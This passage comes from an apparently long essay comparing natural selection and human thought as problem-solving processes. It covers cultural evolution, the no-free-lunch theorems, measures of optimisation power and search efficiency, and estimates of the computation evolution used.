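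The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has defended a version of the theory that allows degrees of blindness. Some of his evidence comes from the careers of scientists and artists. Their successes are roughly proportional to the number of works they produce, and their success rate does not rise steadily with age, which suggests that they don't learn to foresee what will succeed. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications. But they also found that some scientists consistently write more influential papers than others, which blind luck would not explain. Scientists also discard many bad ideas before publishing, so publication records show little about how they produced their ideas.

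By 2013 Simonton had expressed the theory in formulas. Let p be the initial probability that a person comes up with an idea, u how useful the idea is, and v how far the person already knows that it is useful, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

For a cook who adds salt to a bland soup, p and v might be 0.9 and u might be 1. The idea would then score 0.81 for sightedness and 0.01 for creativity. If p and v were 0.1 instead, the scores would be reversed. Highly creative ideas therefore always have low sightedness, but only because Simonton defined creativity this way. A completely new engine designed on paper would score zero for creativity if the engineer knew for certain that it would run.

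### The sudden human rise

Animals were learning for hundreds of millions of years before one species began to transform the planet. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the sudden change to humans passing on some of what they learn through culture, whereas earlier animals' learning was lost when they died. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the gene pool once. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

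This assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, although much of what people learn is already common knowledge. An estimate in bits gives a smaller ratio. Landauer thought people remember a billion bits from a lifetime. A ten-thousandth of that is 100,000 bits, about 170 times the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated as a limit for human evolution. Bits of memory and bits in a genome aren't strictly comparable, so this is only a rough check, but it still favours culture by a wide margin.

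Pope, an AI researcher, was answering people who expect AI systems' abilities to leap ahead during training, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. He argues that the human leap was possible only because evolution had been wasting nearly all the learning that brains did, and that AI training has no waste on that scale. He concludes that human evolution provides no evidence about how fast AI will develop. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that, by this standard, people would have to discard almost every argument from past cases whose causes they understood.

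Other critics dispute Pope's account of human history. They point out that many animals pass on information, as when the young imitate their parents. If passing on more had been so valuable, animals had plenty of chances to evolve to do it, so these critics suspect that something else changed. Language may have made existing ways of learning from others far more effective, or ideas may have begun to spread well enough to start a second evolutionary process in culture.

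Pope replied that what other animals pass on gives each generation a fixed advantage but does not keep growing. A species that retains half its knowledge from one generation to the next, for example, levels off at twice what it would have without copying. This answers the point about imitation but does not explain why humans came to retain so much more, which Pope says he was not trying to do. The timing does not settle the matter either. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago. This long, slow start is consistent with Pope's account if each discovery makes the next one easier, but also with the critics' suggestion that people first had to make a few crucial inventions.

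## Which process handles more kinds of problem?

Some ants had been growing fungus for food for more than 50 million years when people began farming about 12,000 years ago. Termites and certain beetles could not learn the practice from ants, so they evolved it separately. People often took up farming by copying their neighbours, and have since farmed hundreds of species.

Which process is more versatile depends on whether versatility means the range of problems a process has solved, how well it transfers solutions between problems, or how well it handles new problems. Natural selection has solved an enormous range of problems, but it transfers solutions poorly and cannot prepare for new problems.

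### Range and transfer

Natural selection can act on any chain of causes that starts with a gene and ends in more or fewer offspring, whether it runs through the chemistry of a cell, the shape of a wing or the height of a dam. In his October 2008 essay proposing to define intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, Yudkowsky returned to his example of bees and beavers to show a limit of this range. Selection produced both builders, so it handles more kinds of problem than either animal does. But it cannot put a bee's solution into a beaver's dam, whereas a person who has watched both animals can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

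Selection does reuse parts within a lineage. For example, one protein in the lens of a duck's eye is an enzyme that other cells use to process sugar. Such reuse is possible only if the lineage already has the part and the part is of some use in its new role from the start.

Horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring, is a partial exception to the barrier between lineages. Bacteria can pick up loose DNA, receive it from a neighbour by direct contact, or get it from a virus carrying it from a previous host. An antibiotic resistance gene can therefore evolve in one species and turn up in another. Among animals, one species of whitefly has a plant gene that neutralises some of the toxins plants make against insects.

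These transfers work because nearly all life uses the same genetic code, and because an enzyme that destroys a poison is useful almost by itself. An eye cannot be transferred this way because it depends on too many genes working together in a particular kind of embryo. A bacterium receives genes whether or not they are useful to it, and selection then keeps or removes them, whereas an engineer borrows a part because it suits the job and can alter it first.

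### Problems never met before

The tiger in Yudkowsky's example is very good at catching people. It follows those who run, searches for those who hide, and waits under the tree for those who climb. But it cannot deal with an armoured tank or poisoned meat, because nothing like them affected which of its ancestors survived. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrower still. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but it could not have defended itself if the rules had allowed Kasparov to attack the machine.

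What counts as a new problem depends on an animal's ancestry. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby point out that rats often outwit exterminators. Rats evolved to eat almost anything, so they benefited from testing unfamiliar food cautiously. Poisoned bait is therefore much less new to them than it would be to a tiger.

Selection can handle more kinds of problem than any one of its products, such as a tiger or a rat. In 1975, Japanese researchers found bacteria that could digest waste from making nylon, a material that had existed for only about 40 years. However, selection can respond to a new problem only once the problem affects reproduction, and the lineage has to survive long enough for a useful variant to spread. People can work on a problem that has not yet harmed anyone. In 2022, a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, as a test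 of how to protect the Earth from a larger one.

### The two records, and the wheel

Organisms are still far better than machines at making and maintaining themselves. A tree grows from a seed using air, water and soil, repairs much of its own damage and produces more trees. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives the example of *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives radiation, drying and vacuum that would destroy almost any other cell. Klotz also lists human achievements that no other species has come close to matching, including nuclear energy, space travel and the eradication of smallpox.

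Natural selection and human cognition solve different kinds of problem, partly because they work differently. An organism has to stay alive while it builds something, so natural selection can't use processes such as smelting iron at over 1,000°C. It is impossible to say which process handles more kinds of problem, because there is no agreed way to count them. Flight could count as one problem, or as a separate problem for every size of body and kind of air.

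Both processes have produced rotating devices, and natural selection did so billions of years before people made the wheel. The bacterial flagellum is a long filament turned by a motor in the cell's outer layers, which can rotate more than a hundred times a second. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel, also has a part that spins freely.

No animal, however, has a wheel on an axle. A large living part needs blood vessels and nerves, which would twist and tear if it kept turning. The bacterial motor is small enough for materials to reach it by drifting through the surrounding fluid. An early, imperfect wheel would probably also be worse than the leg it replaced. The biologist Richard Dawkins adds that wheels need roads, and an animal that built a road would help its rivals as much as itself. People avoid these obstacles by making wheels out of dead material, keeping their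 legs while they experiment, and sharing the cost of roads. Selection produced rotating parts first, but people have used rotation far more widely, including in pottery, mills, clocks and turbines.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorems do not make everything equal

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready extended to search in the 1990s, seem to imply that neither process is better in general. They prove that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, giving each problem the same weight and counting only tests of options that the searcher has not tried before.

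A dial with three settings shows why. Each setting either works or does not, so there are eight possible dials. If all the dials in a given set are equally likely and someone finds that setting 1 works, the chance that each of the other settings works depends on which dials are in the set.

| Dials that can occur | Chance that setting 2 works | Chance that setting 3 works |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
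| Only those whose working settings are side by side | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only those whose working settings are never side by side | 0 | 1/2 |

If all eight dials can occur, the first test gives no information about the other settings, so no method of choosing the next one is better than another. Trying the neighbouring setting next helps with the dials in the second row but is a mistake with those in the third.

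Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, then

expected performance of a method = Σ P(f) × (its performance on f)

A method does well to the extent that its strengths match the problems that actually occur. Anyone who prefers one method therefore has to assume something about which problems are likely. Wolpert warns that it is not enough to say that real problems are a special selection, since the second and third rows of the table are both special selections and favour opposite methods.

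Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the equality holds for a set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores of the options in any of its problems always gives a problem that is also in the set. The dials in the second row fail this test, because shuffling can separate two working settings. Only 15 of the 255 possible sets of three-setting dials pass, and only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of four-setting dials. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that when the options form a continuous range, such as lengths or temperatures, the equality fails except in a few extreme cases.

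Natural selection and human thought both depend on regularities like the one in the second row. A genome one mutation away from a good one is usually fairly good, and things that look alike usually behave alike. Both processes would lose their advantage in a world without such patterns, but neither could have arisen there. The theorems are therefore consistent with one process beating the other on every problem that occurs, since the problems on which it would lose may never occur.

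The "no free lunch" theorems also leave out a weakness of natural selection, which has to keep removing the same harmful mutations. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that a method can do worse than random search if it wastes time repeating tests.

### Is human thought general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player ever but is far weaker than an ordinary modern chess program. In their view, people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution and poorly to most others. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence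 with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is correct, but most of those possible problems have no pattern, so no process could handle them. The chess example shows that people can learn chess, but that the highest level they can reach is low. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, so human cognition should get credit for computer chess if selection gets credit for the beaver's dam.

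An older dispute concerns the mechanisms that produce this breadth. In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), Cosmides and Tooby argue that the mind must consist largely of specialised mechanisms, each evolved to solve a recurring problem. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* compares the idea to a Swiss army knife. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. One general alarm would be less useful, because a monkey that heard it would not know whether to climb a tree, dive into a bush or search the grass.

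Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. What counts as a mistake differs from one area of life to another, so a general learner has no single measure of success. For example, avoiding relatives as sexual partners increases fitness, but refusing to help them can reduce it. A general learner would also have far too many possible actions to consider.

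Their remaining argument is that some facts about fitness cannot be observed within a single lifetime. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, genes for helping a relative spread if C < rB, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For a full brother, r is one half. Suppose a woman could give up one child so that her brother has 1.5 more. Her genes do better if she refuses, since 1 is more than 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. But her brother gains if she helps, and so does their mother, who is equally related to the two of them, so mother and brother both have reason to teach her the wrong rule. She cannot observe the right rule herself, but natural selection can find it because it acts on differences in outcome over thousands of generations. In the parity problem, by contrast, a learner could find a rule that selection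 could not.

The argument is strong evidence that people inherit some of their goals and fears, but weaker evidence that they reason with separate mechanisms. A creature could inherit a distaste for incest and a fear of snakes and still use one general method to work out how to avoid both. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) similarly proposes that inherited biases direct attention and learning towards what matters. Young animals can also copy adults, whose survival is some evidence that their habits work.

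Burkart and colleagues review evidence for a general factor, called g, in tests of ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. The results for other animals are mixed.

| Animals tested | Did the researchers find a general factor? |
|---|---|
| Mice, in most studies | Yes, usually explaining 30–40% of the variation |
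| 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children | No, in either species |
| 99 chimpanzees, with a similar set of tests | Yes, and it was partly heritable |
| 99 apes and monkeys of seven species | No |
| 24 kinds of primate, comparing averages | Yes, and it predicted 85% of their rankings |

The seven-species study, *A Modular Mind?* (2012), had a negative result. Burkart and colleagues suspect that such results come from small samples and from comparing species of similar ability. They may be right, but small samples also make the positive results for chimpanzees less certain.

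A general factor would not prove that a general mechanism exists, either. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of the mind. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and seats than cheap ones, but no single part is responsible for all three. Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which separate abilities become correlated because they help each other develop. Conversely, if a general mechanism worked equally well in everybody, a test of differences between people could not detect it.

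How people handle problems unlike any their ancestors faced is better evidence. Nobody inherits a mechanism for algebra, yet an experienced student can solve an equation quickly and with little effort. Burkart and colleagues call such a skill a secondary module, one built through learning and practice. It can look the same as an inherited one, so speed and ease do not show that a skill is innate. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* adds that specialised mechanisms evolve through repeated encounters with the same problem, whereas innovation deals with new ones.

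Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which deals with new ones, and accept that humans have both. They suggest that improvisational intelligence came from combining many specialised mechanisms, with further adaptations to control how information moves between them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how people solve so many kinds of problem, which makes little difference to the comparison with natural selection.

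### Does general intelligence help a species last?

Klotz asks whether solving many kinds of problem is a good way to survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, for at least 2.7 billion, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to burrow or live in water, and to eat many kinds of food. Biologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Larger-brained mammals today face a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. Klotz also argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. He concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and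 therefore urges caution about building it artificially.

The comparison of ages is unfair because it compares one species with whole groups. Horseshoe crabs have included many species, most of them now extinct, and the human lineage goes back just as far as theirs. Klotz acknowledges a related problem, that the long-lived groups are the ones that happened to survive. Past mass extinctions are also weak evidence about general intelligence, since no species at the time had anything like human intelligence.

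Other organisms endangered themselves before people did. Cyanobacteria released oxygen into the air, which poisoned much of the life of the time and may have helped to cause a global ice age. They had no intelligence and could neither foresee the danger nor stop. But human technology can do damage much faster, and Klotz is right that people have so far created such risks more quickly than they have learned to control them. The evidence covers only one species over 300,000 years, so nobody can tell whether foresight will reduce the risk of extinction more than technology increases it.

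## Can both be measured on one scale, and at what cost do they get results?

Although nobody can count how many kinds of problem natural selection and people have solved, it is possible to compare their results on a single problem. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. One ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and finds what share of them are at least as good as the outcome reached. Then

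optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

The best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits, and the second best scores 2, because two of the eight are at least as good. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal for judging rougher methods.

### Three searchers with the same score

Suppose a machine has 20 on-off switches. The more switches are set correctly, the better it runs, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations is perfect. Someone who tries combinations at random needs about a million tests on average to find it. A breeder starts with 50 combinations, keeps the best in each round and varies them to make the next 50, and succeeds after 20 rounds, or 1,000 tests. A designer who understands the machine rules out all but 19 combinations on paper and then needs ten tests on average.

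All three score 20 bits, because optimisation power depends only on the outcome. Early readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it should also depend on the number of trials. One of them complained to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in a discussion in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), that a brainless search through every possibility gets the maximum score. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. If each searcher is allowed only 1,000 tests, the random one has a 0.1% chance of finding the perfect setting, and the best setting it finds will typically score about 10 bits. The breeder still scores 20. A limit on tests therefore separates the searchers, but the size of the gap depends on the limit.

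Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, include the cost in the measure itself. They define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(cost of random search / actual cost)

so each additional point means a tenfold saving.

| Searcher | Tests | Optimisation power | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | about 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 0 |
| Selection | 1,000 | 20 bits | 3 |
| Designer | 10 | 20 bits | 5 |

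In this example, K is Yudkowsky's score minus log₂ of the number of tests, converted from bits to powers of ten. The score is 20 bits, so the subtraction leaves 0, 10 and 16.7 bits, which are then divided by 3.32 to convert them.

Search effort can be measured in tests, time, energy or anything else, and the choice can change which optimiser ranks higher. Suppose each test takes a day, 50 tests can run at once, and the designer has to study the machine for 100 days first. Random search would then take 57 years, selection would take 20 days, and the designer would take 101 days, testing all 19 remaining settings on the last day. Measured in time, K is 3.0 for selection and 2.3 for the designer.

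Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to two organisms. The first is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards food by following a chemical signal and covers ten cell lengths in about 100 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin use the rate at which wandering cells spread out to calculate that an undirected cell would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. K is therefore about 2.2 or 2.3. Another common formula for random movement would halve the wandering time and lower K to about 1.9 or 2.0.

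The second organism is a flatworm kept in barium chloride. Most worms lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 genes have a different level of activity in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm had to change ten of these, which allows 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

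Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but it depends almost entirely on the number of genes being ten. If three genes were enough, there would be only 3.3 billion combinations, the cells could try them all in 112 years, and K would be about 3. The worm's cells also inherited ways of responding to stress, so some of the saving is due to earlier natural selection, which K does not separate from whatever search happened in those 37 days. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the description of random search used to calculate it.

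### What the scores depend on

Yudkowsky's measure also needs a baseline. A stretch of 1,000 DNA bases has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the best one scores 2,000 bits if all are equally likely. That score covers everything that happened since the DNA was random. But if the best sequence arose by a single mutation, and the baseline contains only the parent's sequence and the 3,000 sequences one change away from it, the score is 11.6 bits and covers only that last step.

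The score also depends on how the outcomes are divided. If a lamp has an off position and seven levels of brightness, turning it off scores 3 bits when each position counts as a separate outcome, but only 1 bit when the outcomes are "on" and "off". Adding bad options also raises the score. Choosing the best of eight doors scores 3 bits, and adding 792 doors that are visibly bricked up would raise that to 9.6 bits without making the choice any harder.

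How improbable an outcome seems also depends on what the observer knows. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair imagines space probes that land all over a foggy planet and then roll towards each other. This is surprising until someone discovers that the planet is covered in craters. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a reader objected that by this standard, someone who knew everything would never see an optimiser. Altair replied that the score measures how much optimisation occurred relative to an expectation, and was not meant to define optimisation.

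Armstrong's main criticism was that the score shows how hard an outcome would be to find by chance, but not how good it is. A solution could score 10,000 bits more than the best human one and be only slightly better. The score can also mislead as a measure of difficulty. One respondent compared subtraction with solving a logical formula. If exactly one 20-digit binary number gives the right answer in each case, both answers score 20 bits, although subtraction is easy and nobody knows a fast general method for solving large formulas.

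K does not solve this problem. A calculator that subtracts in one step gets a K of 6, while a program that solves the logic puzzle in 1,000 steps gets a K of 3. A high K can therefore mean a capable searcher or an easy problem. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying that difficulty depends on who is searching. Solutions that are close together for a human, he argued, may be far apart for natural selection, as with the pump whose cylinder and piston had to be widened together.

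### Where does natural selection's ranking come from?

Yudkowsky's definition uses a "preference ordering", but natural selection has no preferences. Altair drops the word "preference", lets the analyst supply any ranking, and measures the change in score between two moments. For example, if three coin flips are ranked by number of heads, two heads score 1 bit, because half of the eight possible results are at least that good, and three heads score 3 bits. Going from two heads to three counts as 2 bits, and going back counts as −2. If the ranking is by mean fitness, selection gets a negative score in the Hawk-Dove game, because mean fitness falls as Hawks spread.

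If the ranking can be chosen freely, even a pebble scores highly, because it ranks first by similarity to itself. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the bits needed to state the goal against the score. Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence and someone claims that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. The result scores 30 bits, but specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so the claim gains nothing. If the next 30 flips give the same sequence, the claim gains 30 bits over chance because it predicted them all. Biologists can similarly test a ranking inferred from some lineages by using it to predict what they will find in others.

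### Attempts to include how much better an outcome is

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a score that depends on the value of outcomes and not just their rank. One candidate takes the average value of a random outcome, measured from the worst possible one, and uses the share of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. A smaller share gives a higher score. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10, the best accounts for 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. But adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits. Another problem is that the second best of three outcomes scores zero whatever it is worth, because the worst contributes nothing to the total.

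Another candidate measure came from the researcher John Wentworth's work on the link between maximising value and shortening descriptions. In this measure, the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected value, so multiplying all the values by ten multiplies the bits by ten. Because the values have no natural unit, the number of bits is arbitrary. The essay did not find a satisfactory measure.

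Altair considers the gap less serious for natural selection. A planner has to know how much better one outcome is than another to choose between gambles, but selection does not choose between gambles, so a ranking may be enough to describe it. However, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks cannot be added or averaged over time. Anyone comparing two histories therefore has to pick a single moment in each, such as the worst or the middle-ranking one, and the choice is arbitrary.

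### Active information

The mathematician William Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. He uses a measure much like Yudkowsky's and K. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, define

active information = log₂(q / p)

where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the search in question does. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight random tries have eight chances in 100,000 of opening it. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so eight tries are 32 times more likely to succeed. Knowing that the digits are even is therefore worth 5 bits.

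In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks ask where a successful search's advantage comes from. A later paper proves that if all possible searches are equally likely, at most a fraction p/q of them succeed with probability q or better, where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds. This suggests that a good search is as hard to find by luck as the target. The arithmetic is correct, but what follows from it is disputed. Dembski argues that the information must come from an earlier source, and he was still applying the idea to the origins of life in *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future.

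Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, reply that most of these "possible searches" ignore fitness, and some even go downhill. Any process in which fitter organisms leave more offspring belongs to the small fraction that do well. They imagine a simple hill-climbing search that starts at a random sequence of 1,000 bases, checks the 3,000 sequences one change away, and moves to the fittest. After one step, it is about 3,000 times more likely than a random draw to reach the best sequence, which is 11.6 bits of active information. After 49 steps on the smoothest landscape, it is 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ times more likely, or about 356 bits. Even if every sequence has a random fitness, the search typically stops at one fitter than 99.98% of the rest.

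This can happen without anyone choosing the landscape. Felsenstein and English explain that fitness landscapes are much smoother than random ones because physical interactions are mostly weak at long range, so changes to different parts of a genome often have fairly independent effects. They leave it to cosmologists to explain why physics is like this. They also object to treating evolution as a search for one small target, since a species can flourish without finding the best genotype.

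Yudkowsky regards a highly improbable good outcome as strong evidence of an optimisation process, an inference that resembles Dembski's. But natural selection is itself such a process, so the score alone is no reason to infer a designer rather than selection. One of his readers added that the evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have achieved. If any optimiser would have reached at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

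### How much did evolution use?

In nature, a trial is usually a whole life, and the number of lives is enormous. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) collected estimates to work out what it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence on a computer. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, along with 10¹⁹ insects. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, though the lower figure is smaller than the number of bacteria and similar cells alive now.

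They then counted neurons, assuming that the important steps towards intelligence happened in nervous systems. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons in the world. They raised this to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. Before farming, all human brains together contained fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

They estimate that simulating 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years, with the simulation finishing within one year, would take a computer capable of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The low end appears to be a mistake, because their simplest neuron model needs about one operation per second for each neuron, which gives 10³⁴. With that correction, the total over the year would be between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

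Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. In the calculation, quoted in the essay *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations per second, or about 10⁴¹ over a billion years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecast underestimated how fast the computing power available for AI would grow, but the estimate for evolution does not depend on that growth.

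Ahuja and Schmidt compare later figures in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

| What the estimate covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| Animal nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| The whole Earth, from the energy it receives from the Sun | 10⁴⁵ |
| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

They also made their own estimates from the energy that animals and their brains use, which gave upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, close to Cotra's figure.

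These figures estimate what it would take to imitate evolution on a computer, not what evolution itself used. The largest come from simulating the surroundings, which already existed in nature. Evolution did use energy, however. Photosynthesis captures roughly 10¹⁴ watts, or about 3 × 10³⁰ joules over a billion years.

It is also unclear how much of the total to attribute to a single product such as the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. They think that an engineer who avoided this waste could produce intelligence with far fewer operations, but they cannot say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

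There is also a reason to raise the estimate of the resources evolution needed to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, a fair estimate would include the resources used on the other 999,999. People would still find themselves on the planet where it evolved, so their existence is poor evidence that the process needed few resources. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to a factor of a million for this. Similarly, if one designer succeeds after ten tests and hundreds of others fail, a fair count would include the tests run by those who failed.

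### What belongs in the human bill?

Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An earlier report from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so figures based on her estimate could be 100 times too high or too low. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, the totals are as follows.

| What the bill includes | Operations |
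|---|---|
| One hour of a designer's thought | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| The designer's first 30 years, including school | 10²⁴ |
| All human thought so far | 10³⁵ |
| All of this and the evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used is more than 10²² times what an hour of human thought takes. It is still 10¹⁷ times as much when the thinker's upbringing and schooling are included, and a million times as much as everything anyone has ever thought. The food energy used by everyone who has ever lived, about 10²² joules at 100 watts each, is also far less than the energy life has captured. (The world now uses 10²² joules, mostly from fuel, about every 16 years.) But if the evolution of the brain is counted too, human thought can't take less than evolution, because its total includes evolution's.

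*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that counting only a lifetime assumes human cognitive ability comes mostly from learning, whereas counting evolution assumes it comes mostly from the brain's initial structure and its way of learning. Nobody can separate the two contributions, so nobody can say which of these totals is correct in general.

It makes more sense to choose which computation to count according to the question. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, although the chess computer had to search afresh in every game. Similarly, a designer is educated once and then works on many problems. Spread over 100,000 working hours, the designer's first 30 years add 10¹⁹ operations to each hour, about three times what the hour itself takes. Somebody deciding how to improve an enzyme tomorrow can therefore nearly ignore the computation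 that went into education and entirely ignore what went into evolving a brain. But bacteria in a flask also start with billions of years of selection behind them, so it is fair to compare the designer's next hour with the next few generations of bacteria, not with the whole history of life. Either can take less computation, depending on the problem.

### Is evolution dumb and slow?

Comparisons like these tend to present evolution as a dumb, slow method with enormous resources. Some people object that this treats it as a program that a better one could replace. Evolution happens wherever things that copy themselves differ in ways that affect the copying. It tests a variant's effects in the real world, including effects that no designer would have thought to model. Not all new variants come from random errors, since bacteria also take in one another's genes. Evolution also has no fixed speed.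 A human generation takes decades, a bacterium can divide in under an hour, and a computer can copy a file in milliseconds.

Evolution is certainly fast in trials per second. If the world's bacteria divided only once a year, they would produce more than 10²³ new cells every second. But people who call evolution slow usually mean the time that one lineage needs, and trials in other species do little to shorten that. "Dumb" refers to how little each trial contributes, and the thoroughness of the test is part of the problem, because it usually takes a whole life. The objection is right about bacteria and anything else that copies itself quickly, but not about large animals.

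## Does natural selection count as intelligent?

Calling evolution dumb assumes some definition of intelligence, and there are many. The AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71, of which 18 came from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from other AI researchers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that the dictionary and psychological definitions only describe intelligence in terms of other human abilities, so they are little use for judging anything that isn't human. François Chollet, another AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that people apply even the more general definitions unevenly. Evolution achieves goals in many environments and adapts to change, as several accepted definitions require, but it is so unlike people that they don't call it intelligent.

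How intelligent natural selection appears depends mostly on whether the definition of intelligence penalises waste and on whether a process without intentions can have goals.

### Intelligence and wealth

If intelligence is raw optimisation power, natural selection has a great deal of it, since an eye or an enzyme is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Yudkowsky, however, did not equate intelligence with optimisation power. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. For example, someone who buys all 14 million possible tickets in a lottery is certain to hold the winning one. That outcome represents 23.7 bits of optimisation, but achieving it takes only money.

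Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys a phone uses the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. This explains the phone but not the lottery, which the buyer wins without anyone being clever. Even with the phone, the buyer gets the score for intelligence that belongs to the engineers. Natural selection resembles the lottery buyer because it owes much of what it has achieved to its resources, which are billions of years and an enormous number of lives.

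### Dividing by the resources used

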